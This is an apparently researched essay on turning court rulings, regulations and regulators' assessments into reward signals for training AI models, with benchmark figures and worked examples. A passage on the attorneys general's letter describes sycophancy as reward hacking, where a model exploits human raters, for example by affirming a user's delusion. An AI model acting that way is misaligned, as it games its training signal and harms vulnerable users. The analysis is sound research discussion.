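| Default judgment | The defendant did not respond | Weak evidence of "unlawful" |
| Summary judgment | The important facts are not in real dispute, and one side wins on the law | Usually a sound label for the acts that the judge discussed |
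| Judgment after a trial | The plaintiff proved the violation or did not | "Unlawful" or "not proved" |
| Settlement approved | The terms are acceptable | None |

A ruling that a violation was not proved doesn't establish that the conduct was lawful. A plaintiff in a civil case generally has to show that a violation is more likely than not, so a judge who thinks a violation is 40% likely will rule for the defendant.

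A data builder can have the extracting model record the stage of the case, which party each holding concerns, and whether each statement of fact is an allegation or a finding. A corrected version of the Wilmington step would name the committee instead of the bank, give the complaint as its source, and carry no reward. Current models should do this much better than text-davinci-003 did, though a lawyer should check a sample. The dataset will be smaller, because many opinions address only the early stages of a case.

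### Hints of the outcome in the facts

Even a final judgment has a drawback as a source of facts, because judges write their opinions after they have decided and tend to select and describe the facts in a way that fits the result. A model can then infer the result from the description without learning any law.

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested whether summaries of case facts reveal the outcome, using 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. A language model wrote the summaries under instructions to leave out the outcome, but human experts still found hints of it in about a quarter of the 1,128 test claims. The researchers then had a language model pick out 200 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "respondents failed to". A simple classifier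 trained on those phrases alone, 4% of the phrases available, predicted outcomes better than doctoral students in employment law who worked from the same summaries.

The M&T steps contain the same kind of hint. In one, the bank "failed to monitor" the plan's investments. A model could predict "negative" from the word "failed" without understanding fiduciary duty, which is another reason to be careful with the 78%.

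When Watson and colleagues removed the 200 phrases before training, performance hardly fell, so the summaries also contained other useful information. But the list of phrases was rough, so some hints probably remained. A law professor and a doctoral candidate who judged a sample of 30 agreed with each other on 73%, and the language model's choices matched the professor's on only 53%.

It is safer to take the facts from documents that the parties filed before the decision. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) did this for 102,721 civil cases in state and federal courts across 12 US states. At each filing, a model forecast whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was already on the record. The forecasts were right for 61% of documents, against 45% for always predicting a settlement. Forecasts that gave a win or a loss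 a probability above 90% were right 95% to 97% of the time, but only about one document in twenty had such a forecast.

These figures are not directly comparable with Nay's, because the forecasts had three possible outcomes and covered many areas of law. The model was a fairly conventional statistical one that used features a language model had extracted, so a stronger system might do better. Still, the forecasts are closer to what a legal reward requires, because an agent deciding whether to act has only the facts available beforehand, without a judge's narrative that hints at the answer.

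### Policies trained on real rulings

Researchers have since trained models on court rulings, most successfully in China, where published criminal judgments contain the facts, the articles of law applied, the charge and the sentence. In *JPO*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 2024 to 2026. They first trained models to imitate about 240,000 worked examples, in which a larger model reasoned from the facts to the articles, charge and sentence, and then used reinforcement learning on 9,691 cases.

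Three quarters of the reward in that second stage came from the required format and from agreement with the court. For the articles, the reward is the share of the model's citations that are correct, multiplied by the share of the court's citations that the model found. If the court applied two articles and the model cites those two plus a wrong one, it gets 2/3 × 1, or about 0.67. Sentences get partial credit:

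sentence reward = e^(−ξ × |predicted − actual| / actual)

The number ξ sets how quickly credit falls as the error grows. At ξ = 3, which Kang and colleagues used in evaluation, a prediction of 30 months when the court gave 24 is off by 25% and scores about 0.47. The remaining quarter of the reward was for complete, coherent reasoning.

For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning raised the score for charges from 0.85 to 0.92, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score for sentences from 0.39 to 0.54. Without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning reached only 0.74 and 0.30. *LegalEvolver* (2026) describes a related system, trained with GRPO on 1,448 Chinese cases, that can search legal sources before it answers. In India, Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues (2025) used PPO with feedback from an AI grader to train *ReGal* to predict and explain judgments, but it did worse than models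 trained by imitation alone. The Chinese researchers had an advantage because a program could check their models' answers against the court's record.

Rulings can therefore supply a workable training signal. But Kang and colleagues reward a model for the legal task of stating what a court decided in someone else's case. They do not test whether the model's own conduct becomes more lawful, and their data would be poorly suited to training it to act lawfully. Each record includes a charge and a sentence, so the model learns which crime a set of facts amounts to but sees almost no examples of conduct that a court found lawful. Part of the reward also favours predicted sentences close to the usual one for the charge, which makes predictions more accurate but teaches the model to treat past practice as correct.

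### Which disputes reach a judgment

Even if a developer uses only final judgments and reads every one correctly, the collection will be unrepresentative, because most unlawful acts never lead to a lawsuit and many lawsuits end without a decision. In the sample Lera and colleagues studied, 34% of cases settled. They cite an earlier estimate that about two thirds of cases settled in two federal districts.

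The standard account of which disputes go to trial is a 1984 model by George Priest and Benjamin Klein. Suppose a trial over a $100,000 claim would cost each side $20,000 more than a settlement. If the plaintiff puts her chance of winning at 60%, she expects to net $40,000 from a trial. If the defendant puts her chance at 50%, he expects a trial to cost him $70,000. Any settlement between those two figures leaves both better off than they expect to be after a trial. But if she puts her chance at 80% and he puts it at 30%, she wants at least $60,000 and he will pay at most $50,000, so they go to court.

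With these costs, a trial happens when the two estimates differ by more than 40 percentage points. Such a gap is most likely in cases close to the legal dividing line, where a small difference in reading the evidence changes the expected winner. Tried cases are therefore a selected sample of uncertain ones. In the simplest version of the model, plaintiffs win about half of these trials. According to Lera and colleagues, later studies confirmed the selection but not a uniform 50% win rate.

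In Lera and colleagues' data, settlement was most common at low to intermediate uncertainty, where more than half of the documents came from cases that settled. The share was about a third among the most uncertain cases and about a quarter among the clearest, perhaps because a defendant with no defence may not respond and a court may dismiss a hopeless claim. The researchers warn that some of this pattern comes from how they measured uncertainty. If the pattern holds, the court record overrepresents cases at both ends of the uncertainty range.

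This example shows how selection affects a reward model. Suppose that 400 of 10,000 advertisements are unlawful and the other 9,600 are lawful. Courts rule on 12% of the unlawful ones and 0.5% of the lawful ones, since people sometimes sue without good grounds.

| | Unlawful | Lawful | Share unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All advertisements | 400 | 9,600 | 4% |
| Reach a judgment | 48 | 48 | 50% |
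| Never reach a judgment | 352 | 9,552 | 3.6% |

Half of the advertisements in the 96 judgments were unlawful, so a model trained on them will overestimate how likely a new advertisement is to be unlawful. If it gives a probability of 80%, the odds are four to one. But unlawful advertisements were 24 times as likely as lawful ones to reach a judgment, so the odds for an advertisement picked from the whole population are 4/24, or one to six, which is a probability of about 14%. If an agent refused to publish anything rated above 50%, most of the advertisements it refused would be lawful. An advertisement is more likely to be unlawful than lawful only if the model rates it above 96%.

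The calculation assumes that the courts decided correctly and that selection depends only on lawfulness. If so, the correction lowers every advertisement's log-odds by the same amount, ln 24 or about 3.2, and leaves their order unchanged. A developer therefore needs the correction to set a threshold for refusing, but not to tell which of two drafts is safer.

In practice, which disputes reach a court decision also depends on money, evidence and access to lawyers. Lera and colleagues note that small, routine claims dominate American state courts, and that companies often bring them in bulk against people who have no lawyer. A model trained on that record would learn much more about unpaid bills than about the wrongs those people suffer but cannot afford to take to court. This kind of selection also distorts the order of the scores, which no single correction can fix.

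The best remedy is probably to have lawyers label a random sample of ordinary acts. In the example, a sample of 1,000 advertisements would contain about 40 unlawful ones, enough for a rough estimate of the true rate. The developer could then weight each unlawful judgment by 1/0.12, or about 8, and each lawful one by 1/0.005, or 200. Weights that large magnify labelling errors, because one mislabelled case would count as 200 advertisements. Assuming that every unchallenged advertisement was lawful would be a worse mistake, because it would mislabel 352 of the 400 unlawful ones.

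### Judges who disagree

Two judges may also decide the same case differently, and in some fields researchers have measured by how much. In a 1974 study by Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge, 50 federal judges in and around New York proposed sentences based on the same 20 case files. For one man convicted of extortion, the proposals ranged from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Federal sentencing guidelines, which took effect in 1987, were partly a response to such disparities.

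For asylum, the best-known figures are in *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag. Colombians who applied in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Applicants did not choose their judge, so differences between their cases are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

A single grant or refusal from that court may reflect the judge more than the applicant. The findings also weaken Nay's contrast between courts and ordinary raters, since judges are human raters too, although they must give reasons and parties can appeal their decisions.

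A data builder can keep the judge's identity with each label and estimate two quantities together:

log-odds of a grant = strength of the case + leniency of the judge

On this scale the two Miami judges are about 4.9 apart, more than the whole correction for selection in the advertising example. The method needs many cases from each judge and nearly random assignment, because otherwise a judge who happens to get weak cases will look harsh. With these estimates, the developer can score a new case as an average judge would see it, or calculate what share of judges would rule against it. The share is more useful for guiding an agent's conduct, because a cautious developer might have the agent avoid any act that one judge in five would condemn, and an average score would not identify those acts.

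Ordinary civil litigation may need less of this. Lera and colleagues found that information about judges and law firms added little to their forecasts once the forecasts included the record and the outcomes of similar cases. They caution that a judge's influence may already be reflected in those outcomes.

### Delay, reversal and changes in the law

M&T added the Wilmington funds in 2011. The employees sued in May 2016, Geraci ruled in September 2018, and the settlement became final two years later. In a similar suit against Citigroup, which began in October 2007, the employees didn't get permission to sue as a group until November 2017, according to Groom Law Group's chart of such cases, *Proprietary Funds Litigation* (2019). Court labels are thus mostly about conduct from years ago, so the builder should record when the conduct took place as well as when the court ruled. A new practice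 has no court labels, so the builder has to use expert labels until a court rules on it.

Appeals courts can also undo a ruling. In June 2017 a trial judge found for the investment company Putnam in another dispute over a company's own funds, partly because the employees had not proved that they lost money. Groom Law Group records that an appeals court set aside part of that judgment in October 2018. The appeals court held that the employees had shown enough of a loss for the case to continue and sent the question of breach back to the trial judge. A dataset compiled in early 2018 would have listed the case as a win for Putnam, but from that October the correct label was "undecided".

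Nay's collection included federal district courts but not the federal appeals courts above them, so it would have missed a reversal like this one. Lawyers check for reversals with a citator, a database that lists how later courts treated each decision. A data builder can run the same check before every training run and hold back new rulings until the deadline for an appeal has passed.

Changes in the law are harder to trace because nothing happens to the old case. Federal pension law restricts dealings between a retirement plan and companies connected to it, with many exemptions. Some appeals courts used to dismiss employees' claims under this rule unless they alleged more than its text required. In April 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled that employees need not do so and that the defendant must raise any exemption. Earlier dismissals on that ground are now poor guides to how a court would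 treat the same complaint.

The 2025 ruling changed what employees must write in a complaint, but not what those who run a plan may do. If a label records only that the defendant won, a builder can't tell whether it is out of date. If the dataset also lists the reason for each decision and the statutes and precedents behind it, the builder can find every label that relied on the old pleading rule and review only those. Testing on cases that began later than the training cases, as Lera and colleagues did, gives some warning when a model's knowledge is out of date.

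Kang and colleagues collected new judgments because the usual Chinese benchmark dates from 2018. That is practical where courts publish hundreds of thousands of criminal judgments. But Nay had only about 500 opinions from five years of American cases on fiduciary duty, including those that decided only a motion to dismiss.

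## Turning regulations and regulators' assessments into rewards

Labels from court decisions mostly concern conduct from years ago, but a developer can start working from the full text of a regulation before anyone has broken it. The text states only general requirements, so to train a model on it, someone has to find or invent cases, decide which ones the regulation forbids, and reward the model for reaching the same verdicts.

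### From a clause to a score

Article 21 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires a company to stop using a person's data for direct marketing once that person objects. To turn this requirement into a reward, the developer first isolates it as a norm, a single statement of what the law permits or forbids. Suppose some customers who bought a coffee grinder have told the shop they want no marketing. In one case, the shop sends their contact details to a seller of coffee beans for an advertising campaign. In another, it sends the same details to the courier delivering their grinders. The developer labels the first case "prohibited" and the second "permitted". During training, the model reads a case and gives a verdict, and a short program awards a point if the verdict matches the label.

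Both cases involve the same personal data, so a filter that only looks for names and addresses can't tell them apart. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains the difference, since it holds that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting. The theory describes each flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions of the transfer, such as consent.

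Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PrivaCI-Bench*, used this theory to build a large set of labelled cases. They covered the GDPR, the EU's AI Act and HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy. They arranged each law as a tree, with chapters dividing into articles and articles into points, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o extract the sender, recipient and so on from the clauses at the ends of the branches. The labels came from very different places:

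| Law | Prohibited | Permitted | Not applicable | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | 19 | 86 | 106 | Court cases in an earlier dataset |
| GDPR | 2,462 | 675 | None | Enforcement records for "prohibited", mainly companies' privacy policies for "permitted" |
| AI Act | 971 | 1,029 | 1,000 | An online compliance checker |

The GDPR row is the most worrying. Public trackers of GDPR enforcement list mainly fines, so they contain many examples of unlawful conduct and almost none of lawful conduct. Li and colleagues used privacy policies as the lawful examples, reasoning that large companies write them carefully to meet the law. But a policy is a company's own account of what it does, and no authority had approved these. One of the two collections dates from 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect, although Li and colleagues kept only the policies in it that had links to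 GDPR provisions. The two kinds of text also read differently, so a model could learn to label stories about a company in trouble "prohibited" and smooth descriptions of data handling "permitted", and score well without learning any privacy law. A model that always answered "prohibited" would be right 78% of the time.

The AI Act had no decided cases because it had only entered into force in August 2024. Li and colleagues took 3,000 routes through the checker's multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o write a short story to fit each one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, runs the checker, although Li and colleagues call it official. The labels therefore depend on how the institute interprets the Act.

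### Context Reasoner

Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context Reasoner*, trained a model on 80% of these cases and tested it on the rest. They started from OpenThinker-7B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained on worked solutions in science and mathematics. In the first stage it learned to imitate 5,080 chains of legal reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written, after a program had checked them for relevance and for the correct verdict. The second stage was reinforcement learning with PPO and the simplest possible reward:

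reward = 1 if the verdict matches the label, and 0 otherwise

| Model | GDPR | HIPAA | AI Act | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.1% | 76.7% | 47.2% | 70.7% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 87.3% | 81.4% | 70.5% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.7% | 87.7% | 81.2% | 86.5% |
| OpenThinker-7B after imitation | 91.7% | 86.0% | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| OpenThinker-7B after imitation and PPO | 92.2% | 88.4% | 84.3% | 88.3% |

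Hu and colleagues report a gain of 17.64 percentage points from the top row to the bottom row. Reinforcement learning contributed 0.93 of those points. In the test set of roughly 1,270 cases, that is about three more correct verdicts on the GDPR, one more on HIPAA and none on the AI Act.

When Hu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and applied PPO directly to Qwen2.5-7B, its accuracy on the AI Act rose by about 20 points. When imitation came first, it had apparently already taught the model most of what it could learn from the reward. PPO after imitation helped more on other tests. It raised accuracy from 71.8% to 75.3% on multiple-choice questions about the facts of a case, such as who the sender was, and from 69.7% to 72.5% on LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks.

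Part of the difficulty with the AI Act came from distinguishing "permitted" cases from "not applicable" ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, the small model Mistral-7B recognised nearly all of the "not applicable" cases but at most 8% of the "permitted" ones. The distinction matters little for conduct, because as far as that law is concerned, an agent may act in either case. A developer interested in conduct could merge the two labels and concentrate on distinguishing them from "prohibited".

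Li and colleagues also found that giving models the clauses that applied to a case, along with its key facts, consistently improved their accuracy. Using a simple keyword search to choose the clauses often reduced accuracy. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GDPR cases, for example, fell from 72% to 43%. An agent that looks up the law before acting therefore needs to find the clauses that apply.

### Safety Compliance

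The same research group then had a model write cases instead of collecting them. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) argued in *Safety Compliance* that disputes over matters such as international data transfers leave out most of what a chatbot or an agent might do wrong. They combined each lowest-level clause with the headings above it and gave the result to DeepSeek-V3.1. For each clause, the model wrote one case that the law permits and one that it prohibits, each with parties, facts, arguments for both sides and a jurisdiction. This produced 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR, half for training and half for testing.

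Hu and colleagues labeled each case by what they had asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to write, so a case counts as prohibited if they asked for a prohibited one. Three doctoral students in computational linguistics and law rated 50 cases for each law and gave average scores above 95% for fit with the clause, coherence and relevance. Verdicts from lawyers who read the cases without the labels would be more informative.

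One reason to want that check is that when Hu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.1 the test cases it had written, it matched the labels only 59% of the time for the AI Act and 64% for the GDPR, where guessing would get 50%. These scores fit two explanations. The task may be hard, because the model knew the relevant clause when it wrote a case but had to work it out when judging one. Or some labels may be wrong, since a story that one clause permits may violate another.

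Training again began with imitation, this time of DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning by Qwen3-8B, and continued with GRPO. The reward also depended on the layout of the answer:

reward = format × (verdict + 1/9)

Format is 1 if the answer follows the required layout, and verdict is 1 if it matches the label. Otherwise each is 0. A correct answer in the right layout earns 10/9, a wrong one in the right layout earns 1/9, and an answer in the wrong layout earns nothing. GRPO sampled five answers per case. If all five follow the layout and three are correct, the average reward is 0.71, so the correct answers score 0.4 above it and the wrong ones 0.6 below. If all five reach the same verdict in the right layout, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the reward for that case.

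| Model | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a safety filter | 48.3% | 48.2% |
| Context Reasoner, 8-billion-parameter version | 57.2% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-8B after imitation | 63.7% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-8B after imitation and GRPO | 66.9% | 77.3% |

Reinforcement learning helped more here, adding 3.2 points on the AI Act and 1.6 on the GDPR, but the best model still got a third of the AI Act cases wrong. Some of the gains may be specific to this dataset, because Hu and colleagues split the cases at random. About half of the test cases were probably written from the same clause as a training case.

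A smaller version of Context Reasoner was right 92% of the time on its own GDPR test, but on these GDPR cases the larger version did worse than Qwen3-8B without any legal training. Both test sets are meant to measure compliance with the same law, so scores on at least one must depend a good deal on other things.

Another drawback of using every clause is that many provisions of the GDPR are addressed to governments and regulators, including a chapter on setting up independent data protection authorities. Cases built on those provisions broaden coverage of the regulation, but they involve decisions that a shop's agent will never have to make.

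### Correct verdicts and lawful conduct

Neither project showed that learning to give correct verdicts changes what a model does. In its main tests, Context Reasoner had to give verdicts, state facts about cases, and answer legal and general knowledge questions. Hu and colleagues tested the second system on verdicts and also used it to sort existing safety data by chapter of the law and to write new cases.

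A direct test would give the shop's agent the customer list, an email tool and an instruction to send the list to the bean seller, then record whether the agent sends it. The training would also have to change, because both systems judge somebody else's conduct and so earn the same point for a correct "prohibited" as for a correct "permitted". To train the agent's own conduct, a developer would use the verdict on its action as the reward, so that a prohibited action lost points.

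The trained models could supply those verdicts, but they make too many mistakes to do so alone. If 4% of an agent's actions are unlawful and the grader classifies both lawful and unlawful actions correctly 77% of the time, about seven in eight of the actions it marks as prohibited will be lawful, and training will wrongly discourage them.

### Graders who read the same rule differently

These rewards also assume that each rule has one meaning. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 made two opposite decisions, both defensible readings of the same rule. The rule was the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift during a lockdown against a deadly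 virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, it locked them in for their own safety. Later it let them out, reasoning that keeping them there would do more harm.

To measure such disagreement, He and colleagues rephrased 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution as requirements. Five open models then judged whether the answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations met each requirement. For 20 of the 56 requirements, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. That share was above 85% for two of them, one on universal equality and one on desiring only humanity's benefit.

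A single dissent is enough to count as a split, so five judges who each independently strayed from the common view 13% of the time would split in about half of all cases. But a developer who used only one of these models as a grader would train on its reading without learning that the others disagreed.

Lawyers handle this problem with canons of construction, which are conventional guides to reading a legal text. He and colleagues wrote 12 instructions based on them. One had the judge keep narrowly to the wording, as textualists do, and another had it read broadly in light of the rule's purpose. They tried these on the five rules that had divided the models most. Giving all five models the same instruction generally reduced disagreement, which was highest or nearly highest for every rule when the models had no instruction. No single canon worked for every rule. Many helped with a rule against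 making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

Without instructions, the models tended towards broad readings. A developer training on real law should have the grader interpret it as the relevant court would, rather than leave the method to the model or pick whichever canon produces the most agreement. The present US Supreme Court puts a law's wording first, while the Court of Justice of the European Union gives great weight to its purpose, so a grader for the GDPR should too.

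He and colleagues also tried rewriting the rules to reduce disagreement among judges. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all judges agree, 0.72 when five judges split 4–1, and 1 for an even split. For this experiment, they used one judge model with each of the 12 instructions in turn, and another model proposed new wordings. In one version, they kept the wording that produced the least disagreement. In the other, they trained the rewriting model with GRPO, rewarding it for agreement among the readings and for staying close to the original text. On conversations they had not used for the rewriting, average entropy for five rules fell from between 0.27 and 0.41 to between 0.02 and 0.10.

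Some of that agreement came from changes in wording. For example, "Your response must discourage and oppose torture" (and slavery, cruelty and degrading treatment) became "must not promote or condone" them. A soup recipe arguably fails the first rule, because it does nothing to oppose torture, but it plainly passes the second. Three of the five revisions turned a duty to do something into a ban on doing the opposite. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. A lawyer would see one, because a company with a duty to protect customers' data must do more than avoid leaking it.

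A developer can't amend the GDPR, but it can write guidance for its grader, much as regulators publish guidance on vague statutes, and check that guidance against the statute and decided cases. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgements may still differ from what the rule's author intended.

### China's tests for language models

Some regulators assess models directly. In China, companies that offer generative AI services to the public must in many cases file with the authorities. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), published by TC260, a technical committee under the national standards body, explains how to assess a model before filing and lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion of the state and harming the national image, but also promoting violence. Nine concern discrimination,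 five concern commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

The provider builds three banks of questions, updates them at least once a month, and draws samples from them:

| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
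|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions that the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The pair of refusal tests is sensible because a model can't pass by refusing everything. It also has a political purpose. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so the model has to discuss these subjects, and the first test penalises any answer that harms the national image.

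A national standard with the same title, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect in November 2025. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as a recommended standard. It keeps the 90% pass mark as a requirement but moves the refusal rates and question bank sizes to an appendix of reference methods. The Georgetown University researchers who published the English translation question how far anyone can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

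Under the 2024 document, the company tests its own model or hires an agency to do it. At least three responsible managers sign an in-house report, which the company submits with its filing. The regulator chooses the criteria, but the company writes the questions and marks the answers. A company can also pass by luck because the samples are small. A model that refuses only 93% of the questions it should refuse will still reach the required 95% in about one in ten samples of 300 questions, so a company that keeps drawing new samples will probably pass before long.

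Both documents also give instructions for training, which is close to a regulator prescribing legal feedback. Providers must treat output safety as one of the main measures of quality during training, and when monitoring finds a problem, they must improve the model with targeted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Annotators who label safety data need training and an assessment, and a second person must approve every label.

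The 2025 standard goes further and suggests that providers use a bank of risky test questions to optimise the model and then test it again. If a provider uses the same questions for both, the second test measures little more than whether the training worked on those questions. Providers should train on one set and test on another set written by different people.

Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, so leading Chinese developers know its tests well. The two documents show what the authorities ask of developers, but not whether or how any company turned the 31 risks into a reward.

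### A warning from American attorneys general

On 9 December 2025, attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to object to "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot output. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025) puts the number of signatories at 42. The letter followed a series of suicides, killings and psychiatric crises, which PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025) lists.

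In a footnote, the Attorneys General define sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), the definition includes tailoring responses to exploit human evaluators. This describes a form of reward hacking in RLHF, where the model exploits the weaknesses of the people giving feedback.

Suppose a user writes that his neighbours are broadcasting his thoughts. One answer congratulates him on working it out, and another gently suggests that he talk to a doctor. If the model is trained on the user's own ratings, the first answer may well get the higher reward, but the attorneys general would prefer the second. To follow their letter, a developer would need labels from people other than the user, such as clinicians, who would judge answers on criteria like whether they confirm a belief that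 shows signs of delusion.

Fox Rothschild, a law firm, reports that the attorneys general regard such outputs as "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users. They argue that existing state laws require companies to warn of risks and avoid selling defective products, and that companies must comply starting at the design stage and continuing after release. On that view, a company's choice of training signal could become evidence in a lawsuit.

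Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 Other AGs Turn to AI Execs* reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal prosecution. The letter sets out how prosecutors read the law, and a court could disagree. A developer might reasonably treat it as a strong reason to collect new labels, but only as weak evidence that any particular answer is unlawful.

### Regulations and regulators as sources of labels

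| | Labels built from a law's text | China's model tests | The attorneys general's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months after the law takes effect, or sooner | Monthly updates to the questions | After reports of serious harm |
| Coverage | Every clause, mostly through invented cases | 31 risks in a model's answers | Sycophantic and delusional output, and children's safety |
| Authority | No more than that of whoever wrote the label | State criteria that companies mostly apply to themselves | Prosecutors' reading of existing law |
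| Political pressure | Mainly when lawmakers write or amend the law | Built into the criteria | Signatories who mostly hold elected office, and a hostile federal government |

Labels built from a law's text are the fastest to produce and have the widest coverage, but they have weaker authority. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the cases, and no public official has confirmed the verdicts. A developer should therefore record the author of each label as well as the clause behind it.

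Regulators' assessments have official backing, but they also reflect current politics. In China the politics are explicit. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a related draft standard on training data, notes that the draft counts censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety. A model trained to pass such tests may comply with local rules by misleading its users about history. In the United States, the conflict is between state and federal government. The attorneys general sent their letter in the same week that President Trump moved by executive order to restrict state regulation of AI. A developer that trained a model on the letter would be aiming at a different target from one that trained on the order, though both targets would have some official support.

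Content tests like China's also miss some of what agents do, because they score only what a model writes in reply to a question. An agent that quietly sends the customer list to the bean seller may write nothing objectionable.

The most useful official labels are decisions about particular conduct, such as the GDPR fines in Li and colleagues' data. These need to be paired with examples of lawful conduct from an equally good source. Privacy policies are a poor source, and regulators' own guidance is a better one. The Federal Trade Commission's guides on deceptive pricing, for instance, explain examples of both honest and misleading discounts. There are few such examples, but a developer could use them to check thousands written by a model.

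## Fitting a legal reward model and training against it

Courts, regulators and lawyers can judge only a small share of the outputs a policy produces in training. For the rest, the developer needs a grader that predicts their judgement and a rule for weighing the legal score against the usefulness score. Researchers have measured how well graders' judgements of written legal answers match those of people with legal training. They have studied the weighing rule less in legal work, but a poor rule can give an unlawful act the highest score even when the penalty looks severe.

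### How well graders match lawyers

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests graders on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, which range from reciting statutes to predicting sentences and drafting indictments. About 30 language models wrote the answers. Legal annotators wrote the marking rubrics, and a program or a language model scored the answers against them. An annotator then checked each pair, and the benchmark includes only those on which the annotator and the automatic score agreed. Graders must pick the better answer in each pair, so guessing would score 50%.

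| Grader | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.85% | 91.81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.54% | 88.73% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general reward model | 78.14% | Not reported |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.84% | 86.14% |
| LegalOne-8B, a language model for legal work | 74.68% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | 74.61% | 79.30% |

The best graders were general-purpose language models prompted to compare two answers. LegalOne-8B did slightly worse than Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size, so skill at legal tasks doesn't seem to make a model good at grading them.

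A reference answer helped most on tasks with a known outcome. On decision tasks such as predicting a criminal sentence, it raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 87.5% to 96.1%. But there is no reference answer when an agent is about to publish a new advertisement, because nobody has yet decided whether that advertisement is lawful, so the 87.5% score is the better guide for new conduct.

To measure agreement between annotators, Huang and colleagues had annotators independently judge 5% of the pairs again. They agreed on 79.20% of these pairs with ties counted and 83.90% without. Claude's 86.85% isn't directly comparable, because it measures accuracy rather than agreement between annotators. Two annotators who each pick the better answer 91% of the time and err independently will agree on only about 84% of pairs, so a single annotator may still be more accurate than the best grader. The check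 covered fewer than 70 pairs, so the true agreement rate could easily be nine points higher or lower. The benchmark also leaves out pairs on which the annotator and the automatic score disagreed, so graders would probably do worse on the disputed questions that lawyers spend much of their time on.

Huang and colleagues also trained their own legal graders on about 39,000 pairs, most of them from judicial exam questions. GPT-5.2 had scored the training answers using reference answers.

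| Grader | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Trained to output a numerical score | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Trained to write out a verdict | 79.0% | 70.8% |
| Prompt and reference answer, no training | 82.3% | 71.1% |

Training the graders produced small and inconsistent gains. Training to output a score made one model worse and the other better. With a smaller set of 6,000 pairs, two of the four trained graders did worse than a prompt alone. Huang and colleagues recommend using a strong general model with a good prompt, and a reference answer where one exists.

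They also checked whether a better grader leads to better output. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each question, and each of ten graders picked one. The best grader raised the average score on two Chinese legal tests from 51.0 to 54.3, and the graders ranked in nearly the same order as on the benchmark. That is encouraging, but reinforcement learning optimizes much harder than choosing among four answers does, so it is more likely to exploit the grader's mistakes.

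Training helped more with a narrower skill. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built a different benchmark, also called LegalRewardBench, that tests whether a grader prefers answers based on the documents supplied. They started from 100 expert questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, and gave four language models ten passages with each question. In half the versions, they removed the passage with the answer, so the right response was to say that the documents didn't settle the matter. Training graders with DPO raised their accuracy by up to 25.6 percentage points. Graders trained mainly on Victorian law also improved by 16.2 points on an American test about housing statutes.

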